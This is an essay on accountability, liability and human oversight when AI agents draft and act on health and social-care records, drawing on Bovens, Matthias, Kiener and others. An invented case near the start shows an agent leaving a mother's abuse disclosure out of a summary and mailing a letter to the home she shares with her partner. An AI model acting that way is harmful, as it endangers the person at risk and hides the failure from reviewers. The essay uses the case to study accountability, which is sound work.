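# Accountability and human oversight when AI acts on clinical and safeguarding information

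## AI agents in clinical and safeguarding work

Nurses, doctors and social workers spend much of their day adding to and acting on written records about the people in their care. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does part of that work. Some systems turn a recorded conversation into a draft note for a professional to check. Others can file notes, book appointments or send referrals. The records cover illness, treatment and safeguarding, the British term for protecting children and adults at risk from abuse and neglect.

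An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of steps and can act through other software. When an agent makes a mistake in a record or a letter, the mistake may take effect before anyone has looked at it, and several organisations will have contributed to it.

### From drafting to acting

A drafting tool produces text that has no effect until a person uses it. A recommending tool offers a judgement, such as a risk score or a suggested next step, which a person then has to carry out. An agent carries out the step itself. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026), written for the US trade body of companies that make electronic health records, uses a colonoscopy referral as an example. A drafting assistant might write the message about scheduling. An agent could identify the eligible patient, check the required information, contact the patient, offer times,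 book one and trigger the preparation instructions, with no person involved unless the agent flags a problem.

Some products span more than one point on this scale. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) describes Magic Notes, a tool for social workers from the British company Beam, which records a meeting, drafts summaries and letters, and recommends follow-up actions. Even a summary can contain a judgement. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) draws together discussions with technology suppliers and council staff, some of whom worried that tools were moving from transcription into interpretation. A reader of the note may then be unable to distinguish between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded.

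The label "agentic" does not reliably indicate how autonomous a product is. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026), Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States and found no shared definition of the term. Technical people tended to use it to mean planning, memory and the use of other software, while people closer to patients tended to mean a fixed workflow that runs automatically. Asking what a system can do without a person's approval is therefore more informative than asking whether it is an agent.

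### The agent's loop

Most current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. In *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025) write a single step as y = a(C). C is the context, which is all the text supplied to the model, such as its instructions and a patient's message. Applying the action a to C yields the output y. A simple drafting tool may do this once. An agent adds the output to the context and repeats the step until a stopping condition is met.

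For example, an agent that handles requests to move appointments works in a loop of reading, planning, acting and observing. Software first fetches the patient's message and the current booking and places both in the model's context. The model then plans a sequence of steps, such as finding a free slot, changing the booking and confirming the change. To act, it produces a command in a fixed format, which ordinary software passes to the booking system. The booking system's reply goes back into the context, and if it shows that the slot has gone, the model proposes another on the next round. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops.

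In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic add memory to the list of parts because an agent that follows a patient for weeks needs to store earlier results and decisions. They also describe reflection, in which the agent checks its own work for gaps and inconsistencies.

The model only produces text, and the connected software acts on it. Whoever sets that software's permissions therefore determines whether a generated letter stays in a folder or goes out in the post. The same model can be used in a harmless drafting tool or in an agent that writes to permanent records. Roberts and Kowalczyk point out that an agent's steps happen faster than anyone can watch, so the log of those steps is the main means of supervision.

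The agent's observations are also limited to what other software sends back. A mailing system can confirm that it sent a letter, but it will not usually confirm that the address was safe to write to.

### Why the output is probabilistic

Unlike a conventional program that follows fixed rules, a language model may give different outputs for the same input. It generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software selects one and adds it to the text. After the words "The patient is allergic to", a model might assign a high probability to "penicillin" and a low one to "latex". Including the patient's record in the context usually shifts these probabilities towards the right answer, but does not guarantee that the output will be correct.

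Many AI systems choose their output partly at random. *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, draft advice for UK civil servants from the Government Digital Service, warns that the same question may get a different response the second time. A professor of medicine told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that a system, when asked which clinical trials a particular patient was eligible for, sometimes answered four and sometimes none.

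Developers can reduce the randomness of the software's output by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software picks the most probable token each time. This makes the output more consistent, but it can still be false because the most probable continuation of a sentence isn't always true. Another interviewee made this point about hallucinations, which are fluent statements with no basis in the source material.

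A probabilistic system makes some errors even when nothing has broken, and these can compound over a chain of steps. If each of ten steps had an independent 99 per cent chance of success, the whole task would succeed about 90 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent a step, it would succeed about 60 per cent of the time. Real steps are not independent, because an agent may notice a failed step and repair it, or may build on a false one. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite research on multi-agent medical systems in which agents that rarely hallucinated alone did so at rates approaching 14 per cent when combined. Roberts and Kowalczyk cite an evaluation of long healthcare workflows in which agents completed only a fraction of the tasks from end to end, and did worse when they had to repeat them. This is a notable admission from a trade body whose members build such systems, though newer models may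 do better.

### The parties and their names

The vendor is the company that makes or supplies the AI system. It often builds on a language model from another company, the model developer. For example, Beam sells Magic Notes, which Haider and colleagues reported runs on models from Deepgram and OpenAI. A council that buys the tool has a contract with Beam and may have no direct dealings with Deepgram or OpenAI.

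The care provider is the hospital, practice, council or care service that uses the system. The practitioner is the doctor, nurse, social worker or other professional who works with it or signs off its output. The patient, or the person or family receiving social care, seldom chose the system and may not know about it. A safeguarding record usually concerns several people, including a child, the parents and sometimes a person one of them has accused.

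In English health and social care, a "provider" is normally the organisation that delivers the care, but the EU AI Act uses "provider" for the vendor of an AI system and "deployer" for the organisation that uses it. Anyone who applies the English meaning when reading the Act will wrongly assign the vendor's duties to the hospital. CELCIS's *AI Glossary for Children's Social Care* uses a third term, "adopter", for a service that uses someone else's AI tool.

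### What these systems do today

Most of the documented use in England is drafting and summarising. In June 2026 NHS England began giving 505,000 clinicians and other staff access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose office assistant (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*). A month later its Midlands region chose the company Heidi as sole supplier of software that listens to consultations and writes the clinical note (Robinson, 2026, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*).

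Social care has moved in the same direction. The best figures come from the Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026), a survey of 110 English councils. Four-fifths used AI in children's services. Of these, 95 per cent used Copilot and 53 per cent used Magic Notes, which councils have to buy separately. Councils that did not reply were about twice as likely as those that did to be rated "requires improvement" by the inspectorate, so the sample leans towards better-rated services. Only 4 per cent of respondents had a written AI strategy specific to children's services and 38 per cent had one for the whole authority, although 74 per cent had issued guidance to staff. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which gives national guidance for both children's and adults' social care, is non-statutory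 and was not published until 20 November 2026.

The main argument for these tools is that they save time. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) reports that a pilot in Swindon cut the time to write up an adult's care assessment from 4 hours to 1.5. That figure does not measure the accuracy of the write-ups. Some councils already plan staffing around the savings. Eichler's *Worcestershire council eyes AI as 22 social care roles face axe* (2026) reports that Worcestershire is consulting on removing 22 full-time social care posts, with Beam's transcription tool taking on administrative work. The union Unison called the posts critical to safeguarding, while the council's deputy leader said the aim was to transform services, not to remove staff.

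Software that acts on records is harder to count. In the Local Government Association's survey, 16 per cent of councils used robotic process automation, which fills in forms and moves data between systems. It follows fixed rules and is not probabilistic. Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. Social Finance heard about work in councils on "task-specific AI agents" during its project *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026), which brought together hundreds of social workers, managers and data staff. techUK, the trade body whose members sell such systems, still describes AI in children's social care as early and exploratory.

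Roberts and Kowalczyk say that agent-like functions already exist in American healthcare, often in administrative workflows that nobody has formally classified as clinical. People interviewed by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues named note-taking, scheduling, billing and prior authorisation, the process by which a US insurer approves a treatment in advance. They also said that vendors marketed systems as capable of autonomous clinical reasoning, while hospitals used them as assistants whose output a clinician had to approve. The researchers concluded that fully autonomous systems did not exist in clinical care. Their interviews ended in December 2025, but a pilot in Utah has since begun to let an AI system issue a narrow set of prescriptions under staged medical review.

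Several of the more ambitious projects are still plans or experiments. An AI triage function for the NHS App would direct patients to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department and reach 200,000 people in its first year. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that health leaders question the evidence for it. In the United States, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reports that a federal research agency chose teams in June 2026 to build an autonomous agent for heart patients, with the goal of having it authorised by the medicines and devices regulator. An agent called MIRA has taken histories, ordered tests and drawn up treatment plans, but only in a simulated record system.

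### What makes the information sensitive

Sensitive information, in health, care and safeguarding, is information whose wrongful disclosure, alteration or omission can seriously harm someone.

A false entry in a record persists because the next practitioner reads it as fact and repeats it in a referral or discharge letter, and an AI tool that later summarises the file will also draw on it. A start-up founder told Aránguiz Dias and colleagues that inserting AI-written histories into permanent records unchecked would, over enough patients, produce "terrible mistakes". Correcting the original entry does not correct the copies, which are shared widely in safeguarding work. In the Local Government Association's survey, 71 per cent of councils receive safeguarding files from the police, schools and the health service as email attachments.

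A wrongful disclosure cannot be undone. A hospital that sends a letter to the wrong person can apologise and ask for it back, but the person has already read it. If the patient fears that person, the patient may be in danger from that day.

Omission is the hardest of the three to notice. A doctor may find an invented diagnosis odd, but a missing sentence leaves nothing on the page to question. One interviewee gave the example of a medication entry without the dose in milligrams. Lacey's contributors feared that fluent summaries with gaps would encourage complacency, and social workers who had used AI tools worried about losing what a family conveys without saying it. The problem is worse in safeguarding because the important sentence is often a small part of a message about something else, so a summary can be accurate on nearly everything and still omit the reason someone needed help.

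### An invented case: the omitted disclosure

In this invented case, a community health service in England uses an agent to handle messages from parents. A mother writes, mostly about feeding her baby and to ask to move the next check-up. Near the end, in two sentences, she says that her partner has been hurting her.

The agent writes a summary that covers the feeding and the check-up but leaves out the abuse. It also drafts a letter thanking the mother for her message and giving the new appointment. Both go into the day's batch for approval. The approval screen shows the summaries and letters, with the original messages behind a link. A nurse approves the whole batch without opening the mother's message.

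The agent then files the summary in the baby's record and sends the letter to the home the mother shares with her partner, the alleged abuser. The record system confirms the entry and the mailing system confirms dispatch, so the loop ends with the task complete and no error in the log. Her partner can now learn from the letter that she has been in touch with the service. The next practitioner to open the record will find a note about feeding, although the mother has good reason to think she has told someone about the abuse.

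## What accountability means, and how it differs from responsibility, liability and oversight

In the invented case, the mother might later ask who is accountable for what happened to her message. The nurse approved the batch, the health service chose the approval screen, and the vendor supplied software that left two sentences out of a summary. All three contributed to the harm, but being accountable for it means having to answer to someone.

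### An actor who answers to a forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) treats accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the conduct, and the actor may then face consequences. An arrangement counts as accountability only if it has all of these elements.

The actor can be a person or an organisation. In a large organisation, so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders struggle to tell who did what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can deal with this by holding to account the whole organisation, its most senior official, any of its members, or each individual in proportion to their contribution. Bovens considers the last of these the fairest, and gives the example of medical tribunals, which try to establish how far one doctor's performance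 met professional standards. This approach has a drawback with an AI agent, because the nurse's click is easy to find in a log, whereas the people who designed the approval screen made their choices months earlier and may work for another company.

The forum can be the actor's manager, but it can also be a court, an auditor or a professional body. The actor must give it both facts and reasons. A log can show that an agent sent a letter on Tuesday, but it does not justify sending letters to a shared home without checking that this is safe.

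Scholars disagree about whether a forum must be able to punish. Bovens holds that some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only passing on information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen cannot impose one but still obtain redress for people. The consequence may be informal, such as bad publicity, and may come from a different body. A forum can also conclude that the actor did well.

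This definition excludes several things that organisations often call accountability. A vendor that publishes its error rates is being transparent, but no particular forum has questioned it about them. A council that asks families for their views before buying an AI tool is consulting them, but it has no conduct to justify yet. A manager who can switch an agent off controls it, but may never have to explain how they used that control.

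### Five ideas that people confuse with accountability

Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish and several other languages have no separate words for accountability and responsibility. English speakers often use the two interchangeably. In work with AI systems, people also confuse accountability with causal responsibility, moral blameworthiness, professional duty, legal liability and human oversight. The differences are easiest to see in cases where one is present without the others.

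Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome. If a patient has an unforeseeable allergic reaction to a correctly prescribed drug, the pharmacist who correctly dispensed it helped to cause the reaction but did nothing wrong and owes no compensation. Objects can also be causes, and the AI agent helped to cause the harm to the mother.

Moral blameworthiness means deserving criticism for what one did or failed to do. A neighbour who suspects a mother's partner of violence and tells nobody, out of indifference, may deserve blame even though they did not cause the violence, have no professional duty to report it and will probably never have to explain why they said nothing.

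A professional duty comes with a role and exists before anything goes wrong. A social worker must keep accurate records even when nobody is harmed and nobody checks them.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty. It often depends on fault, but the European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) explains that under strict liability, a party can be liable without being at fault. For example, a manufacturer that takes every reasonable precaution may still have to pay a person injured by a device with a defect that its tests missed.

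Human oversight means the arrangements that let people monitor an AI system and correct, stop or reverse what it does. A technician who watches an agent all day and can halt it provides oversight, but is not accountable for that work if nobody can ask them why a harmful letter went out. A hospital's chief executive may have to explain an agent's errors to a coroner without ever having watched it run.

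Accountability can also exist when no one is to blame. A coroner may question a surgeon about a death that nobody could have prevented, and accept the explanation. The forum is often where people first settle what happened and who was responsible. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility". A health service that declared the nurse responsible on the first day would have skipped that process.

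### Why an AI agent cannot be the actor

At present an AI agent can cause harm but cannot be held accountable for it. It has no legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties, own property, make contracts and sue or be sued. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, started from this point in a July 2026 statement on AI harms. According to the law firm Freshfields, the group reasoned that because AI systems cannot be liable, responsibility has to fall on people and organisations. Gaddas, Ben Dhiab and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, add that nobody can insure an AI system in its own right and that it has no assets to compensate a patient. As of July 2025, they knew of no court that had held an AI system accountable for harm.

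An AI agent can produce what looks like an explanation of its conduct. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, warns in *AI and the Law* (2025) that such answers are not necessarily reliable, because the model generates them by the same statistical methods as the rest of its output. A practitioner's account can also be wrong or self-serving, but those holding the practitioner to account can cross-examine them, and a practitioner who lies risks losing their career.

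Penalties do not affect an AI system as they affect a person or a company. *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (Chesterman, 2020) considers each purpose of penalties separately. A wrongdoer can pay damages only if it owns property. A fine deters a company because its managers want to avoid the loss, but it would change an AI system's behaviour only if the system were programmed to pursue money. The authorities can stop a dangerous system from operating by recalling the product or revoking a licence, without treating the system as a person. Developers can correct a system after an error, which resembles rehabilitation, without involving a court.

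The law holds companies to account even though, like AI systems, they have no body or mind. But as Chesterman points out, a company consists of people and acts through them, whereas an AI system is only made by people. A forum that summons a company can therefore question its directors.

### Proposals for electronic personhood

Legislators could give AI systems legal personality. States have already granted it to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand. In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they caused. The resolution also listed compulsory insurance and compensation funds as options, and stated that for the time being responsibility had to lie with a human.

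The Law Commission lists three arguments for allowing AI systems to be held liable. Victims would have someone to claim against when no person or company is clearly responsible. Developers might innovate more if they were shielded from liability. AI systems that could be liable might have an incentive to behave safely. This last argument assumes that they would respond to the prospect of a penalty, which Chesterman gives reason to doubt.

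The main practical objection to making an AI system an electronic person is that it could pay compensation only from funds that vendors or users had supplied. Chesterman observes that paying victims from a central fund would be much like compulsory insurance, and that the system's legal personality would be a formality.

A more serious objection is that personhood would move responsibility away from the people and companies that bear it now. A vendor could place each agent in a legal shell with little money in it, and the mother in the invented case would be left with a claim against the shell. The Law Commission calls such arrangements "liability shields". Limited companies create a similar problem, which the law tolerates to encourage investment, but with safeguards that include powers to look behind a company in cases of abuse. Chesterman accepts that lawmakers could devise similar safeguards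 for AI, but expects producers and users to benefit most from AI personhood.

The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already offers a way around the problem of status. A person could set up a company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving it with no human members. Chesterman calls this reading of the law "somewhat tortured".

Hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter opposing the 2017 proposal on ethical and legal grounds. In October 2020 the European Parliament voted by 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, for a resolution that called legal personality for AI unnecessary because harm from these systems nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It proposed holding the operator liable instead, much as a car owner is. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020) argued in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* that rejecting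 legal personality was a mistake, and the Law Commission still treats personhood as an option that lawmakers may increasingly consider. The case for personhood is weak in clinical and safeguarding work, because there is always an identifiable care provider that chose to use the agent.

### The forums in England

Several forums can hold English care providers and practitioners to account. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Each forum asks for different information and applies different standards, so the same conduct may satisfy one but not another.

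| Forum | What it can demand | What may follow |
|---|---|---|
| Patient or family | A reply to a complaint and, with exceptions, a copy of their own data; from registered health and adult care providers, an open account and an apology after a serious safety incident | A complaint to an ombudsman, who can recommend redress, or a legal claim |
| Employer | An explanation from the practitioner, and the records and logs that the organisation holds | Retraining, a warning, dismissal or referral to a regulator |
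| Professional regulator | Relevant records, and evidence at a hearing | Conditions on practice, suspension or removal from the register |
| Data protection authority | Information and documents by formal notice, and access for an audit | A reprimand, an order to change or stop the use of data, or a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Court | Disclosure of documents, and sworn evidence under cross-examination | Compensation or, in a challenge to a public body, an order that cancels its decision |
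| Inquest | Witnesses and documents that bear on who died and how, when and where | A conclusion about the death, and a report on preventing future deaths to which the recipient must reply |
| Safeguarding review | Information from the agencies that worked with the child or adult | Findings and recommendations for those agencies |

Patients and families usually have the strongest interest in an answer but the least power to get one. They can ask for an explanation, but cannot question a vendor's engineers or compel anyone to hand over the full system logs without going to court. Bovens doubted that clients and interest groups always count as full forums, because they often lack the power to judge and sanction. Patients and families also have to know that something went wrong before they can ask about it. In the invented case, the log contains no error, so the mother may learn of the letter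 only when her partner mentions it.

Other forums cover only some people or some events. Professional regulators deal with people on their registers, who include the nurse but not normally the vendor's engineers. An inquest requires a death, and a safeguarding review usually follows death or serious harm. Neither decides who must pay compensation. Safeguarding reviews are mainly meant to improve how agencies work, and they leave disciplining individuals to employers and regulators.

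A forum may have the power to demand an explanation that no one can give. The Law Commission uses the example of a council that must house children in need but is unsure whether a young person is under 18. If a social worker assesses the person's age, a court can ask what the social worker took into account. If an opaque AI system estimates it instead, the council may be unable to show that the system used the relevant factors and ignored the irrelevant ones.

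Commercial secrecy can have the same effect. In *State v Loomis*, a judge relied partly on a risk score when sentencing an offender, and the company that made the score treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, partly because the score was not the only factor.

### Four kinds of responsibility in hospitals

*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on AI in hospitals, mainly in the United States. The team searched four databases for articles published from January 2017 to January 2026 and found 1,065 records. Two reviewers screened these independently, and 22 studies met the criteria. Most were observational or qualitative, and only one was a randomised trial. The studies differed too much to combine statistically, so the team summarised them in words. They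 then examined American laws and official guidance, and recorded a gap only where at least two independent sources supported it.

One gap concerned accountability. The reviewers found that people often conflate four things under that term. Legal liability is exposure to claims and penalties when AI causes harm. Clinical responsibility is the practitioner's duty to review AI output and act on it. Institutional governance covers the hospital's duties when it buys, monitors and oversees a system. Vendor obligations are the supplier's duties on accuracy, updates and transparency. By Bovens's definition, a hospital or vendor is accountable for such duties only when a forum can ask how it met them.

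The reviewers judged all four to be poorly specified. In a study of software that detects blood clots in the lungs, radiologists were responsible for the diagnosis, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed cases. A trial of a sepsis prediction tool did not specify who would be responsible if a patient was harmed. The review also reports that 79 per cent of hospitals use predictive models from the company that supplies their electronic records, and that no framework exists for dividing accountability between hospital and supplier. The 79 per cent presumably refers only to hospitals that use predictive models, because the review elsewhere reports that only 65 per cent of all hospitals use them.

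These examples are too weak to establish the conclusion. Several come from studies of whether a tool worked, which may not report who was responsible for what even if the hospital had decided this. The reviewers also lacked access to two major health databases and registered their protocol only after extracting the data. The four headings can still help a care provider find gaps in its rules. For example, it may have a clear rule about who signs a note but none about who checks the vendor's updates.

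*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026), a guide for clinicians, describes how responsibility shifts towards the practitioner when nobody settles who is accountable. Vendors disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and hospitals point to the vendor's certifications, but the clinician has signed the order. The guide advises clinicians to ask who will be accountable for a tool's failures before the hospital buys it, and to avoid tools that shift liability to them without giving them meaningful control.

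## Whether probabilistic outputs remove accountability

If the mother in the invented case asked why the summary left out the abuse, the vendor might reply that its system is probabilistic, so nobody could have known what it would write about her message. The reply rests on two premises:

1. A person has to answer for an act only if they could foresee, control and explain it.
2. Nobody can foresee, control and explain a single output of a probabilistic system.

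If both are true, nobody has to answer for the output.

Each premise has some appeal. Few people would blame a driver who hits a cyclist during a first, unforeseeable seizure, and no engineer can list in advance the words that a language model will produce. Gaddas and colleagues raise the same difficulty in medicine. They argue that legal liability generally depends on whether someone could have foreseen the harm, but many AI systems are opaque and some keep changing after a hospital installs them. In their view, this dilutes responsibility across doctors, manufacturers and the algorithm. They treat it as a weakness that parties may exploit to escape liability, not as an excuse.

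### Matthias and the responsibility gap

The best-known version of the argument comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias starts from the usual division of responsibility for a machine. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do and is responsible if it departs from that specification and someone gets hurt. The operator, by putting the machine to use, accepts responsibility for any harm it does while working as specified. Both rules depend on control, which for Matthias means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.

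A machine that learns while in use fits neither rule. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer did not program that behaviour and could not have predicted it. Because the system learns by trial and error, it has to make some mistakes to work. Matthias concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap in which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

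He anticipated the objection that a manufacturer can know how often its machines go wrong. He wrote that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance, that is "not a guarantee against errors" and so does not settle who is responsible. Requiring a guarantee sets the standard too high. Drug manufacturers do not guarantee that a drug will harm nobody, yet people still hold them responsible for how they tested it and what warnings they gave.

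The argument also applies less directly to most current clinical tools, because it relies mainly on machines that keep learning in use. A language model's internal settings normally stay fixed until its developer releases a new version. Its output still varies, but a vendor can test the version a hospital will use, thousands of times if necessary. Agents that store memories are closer to Matthias's case, since those memories can change how they act later.

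People controlled some of the decisions in Matthias's medical example, a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias argues that the programmer cannot justly be blamed for a false alarm, having done everything possible to prevent the more dangerous error. But the designers chose to accept more false alarms, and somebody else chose to use the program where no pathologist could check its results. Those people can explain their choices to a patient who received a false diagnosis, even though none of them could have predicted that patient's result.

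### Many hands

A separate argument rests on the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named in a 1980 paper and Bovens describes in large organisations. The problem does not depend on unpredictable machines, and Königs (2022) sets it aside in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* because it also arises in conventional settings. AI adds more contributors. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists product designers, software engineers, managers, researchers and data scientists among those who build a machine-learning system. The care provider adds its own managers, IT staff and practitioners.

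In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that many contributors create an abundance of responsibility. In one of his examples, Carol, an engineer, designs a self-driving car to speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day, the software's mistake and the tyres' weaker grip together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan must each explain their part to the people they harmed. The strength of that obligation may vary with how much each contributed, but the other's involvement does not remove it.

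The same reasoning applies to the vendor and the health service in the mother's case. If either had acted differently, the letter might never have gone out. Each can explain its own decisions even though it did not control the other's.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

The premise that answering for an act requires foresight and control is most plausible when "answering" means taking the blame, because it is unfair to condemn someone for what they could not have known or prevented. That reason does not apply to owing an explanation, which does not involve condemning anyone.

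Kiener illustrates this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver does not deserve blame, but most people would find it callous if he told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. The parents can reasonably ask what happened and whether he took care, and he owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he did his best and could not prevent the death. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it.

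Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, describes a contrasting case from Kiener in which someone opens a door and breaks a vase behind it. That person owes no explanation, because people have no obligation to guard against breaking vases in this way. Giubilini points out that healthcare professionals accept duties of care that other people do not have. A nurse or a health service is therefore more like the lorry driver.

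Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as moral responsibility. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not answerable, because the accident reflects no judgement that the driver could defend or revise. This disagreement matters less for institutions than for moral theory, because a coroner or regulator has to ask for explanations before anyone knows whether there was a fault.

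### What people can foresee, control and explain

People can find out what kinds of error a language model makes, roughly how often, and in what circumstances, even though they cannot predict its exact words. Medicine has long relied on this sort of knowledge. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic cannot always predict which patient will have a severe allergic reaction. The manufacturer is still accountable for its trials and warnings, and the doctor for asking about known allergies. Patients and professionals in the UK can report suspected side effects to the medicines regulator through its Yellow Card scheme, which can reveal problems too rare to appear in the trials.

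Breast screening misses some cancers and recalls some healthy women for further tests. A woman whose cancer it missed can expect the service to explain who read her images, how it checks the readers' work and how its results compare with those of other services, even though she cannot expect anyone to have predicted the error in her case.

People also decide what happens when a system is uncertain. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that classifies bone marrow cells. Doctors diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by whether at least 10 per cent of these cells are plasma cells of a certain kind. The software might give a cell a 52 per cent probability of being a plasma cell. If it displays only "plasma cell", the doctor never learns how close the decision was. The designers could instead make it show the probability, or refer close cases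 to an expert. Although they cannot foresee which cell the software will misclassify, they can explain why they chose one design over another.

In the mother's case, people could make the important decisions without predicting anything about her message. Someone chose to use an agent for messages from parents, some of whom will disclose abuse, and someone set the rules for which messages a person must read in full. Before launch, the vendor or the health service could have tested the agent on messages that mention abuse briefly in the middle of something else. After launch, staff could have compared a weekly sample of summaries with the originals. For each decision, a forum can ask who made it, what they knew and why they thought it was safe.

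The comparison with medicine has limits. A new drug normally goes through trials and licensing, and its contents stay the same from month to month. Some AI tools reach care providers with much less evidence, and an update can change their behaviour overnight. People can still be accountable for using a tool with a known error rate, but only if somebody does the choosing, testing and monitoring that make an explanation possible.

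### Philosophers who deny the gap, and what may remain of it

"Responsibility gap" can refer to several problems. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes five of them. After a harm, there may be nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame, or nobody to pay compensation. Before a harm, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent it, or nobody disposed to take responsibility. Showing that nobody deserves blame does not show that any of the other four problems exists.

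Königs asks when a gap in blame would arise. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor precisely predict, without trying to find or reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders. Its unpredictability does not excuse her, because she should have taken more care. Königs argues that people who believe in such a gap face a dilemma. They can claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people, which is very hard to accept, or they can limit the gap to cases where everyone took proper care, and then they need to explain what those cases are and why they matter. Königs does not rule out such cases, but he sees little danger in them because careless people would still face blame and penalties.

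Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if someone can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no gap, and if there is no such person, the demand to hold someone responsible was mistaken. This is persuasive about blame, but a family may still be right to demand an explanation when no one is to blame.

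*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (2023) defends the idea of a responsibility gap against its critics. One criticism is that a doctor who meets the clinical standard of care has done nothing wrong. The paper objects that this assumes meeting the standard is morally sufficient. Another is that investigators can trace a harm to the people who caused it. The paper responds that causing a harm is not enough for moral responsibility, and that causal chains in medicine run through many people. These objections are stronger against anyone looking for a single culprit than against a forum that asks all the contributors to explain their own conduct.

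Some of the gap may remain in punishment. In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), Danaher concedes that the law can fill a gap in compensation by making someone pay regardless of fault, or by creating an insurance fund. But he cites experiments in which people punished those who broke a group's norms, even when doing so left them worse off, and tended to match the punishment to how much the person was to blame. When an autonomous machine causes harm, people will look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. The machine does not deserve this, and Danaher thinks its makers usually will not either, because only intent, recklessness or gross negligence deserves punishment of this kind.

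Danaher and Königs differ over ordinary carelessness. Königs considers it blameworthy and would allow penalties to deter it, while Danaher thinks it does not deserve retribution. *Responsibility gaps and technology* traces such disputes to an older question about how much weight a theory of responsibility should give to reactive attitudes such as resentment. If Danaher is right, a family may want someone punished for an AI error when several people were slightly careless and none was grossly so. They may then want to punish the person named in the log, who is often the practitioner. Investigators therefore have a reason to be careful about blame, but everyone involved still has to explain what they did.

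Danaher argues in a later paper that some responsibility gaps, though not all, are welcome. A doctor with two patients and the means to save only one faces a choice that no reasoning can make wholly right, and delegating it to a machine could spare the doctor part of the burden. Even then, someone has to choose the rule the machine uses to select a patient, and relatives can ask about that rule.

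### How accountability disappears in practice

Organisations can still arrange their work so that nobody answers for an AI system's errors. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies to machine learning. They are the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contribute ("many hands"), the excuse that bugs are unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' ability to own software while denying liability for it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) adds that these barriers result from how companies produce software and how institutions adopt it, which people can change, and that they are not necessarily inherent in software.

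People can avoid explaining an error by calling it part of an accepted rate. *Survey of Trustworthy AI* notes that errors become a barrier to accountability when people expect them and treat them as acceptable. A vendor that has announced a 1 per cent error rate can answer every complaint by saying the error was part of that 1 per cent. But the rate is an average over many outputs, so it does not show why a particular summary was wrong or whether a simple check would have caught the mistake. Hospitals investigate serious infections after surgery even though they expect some infections to occur.

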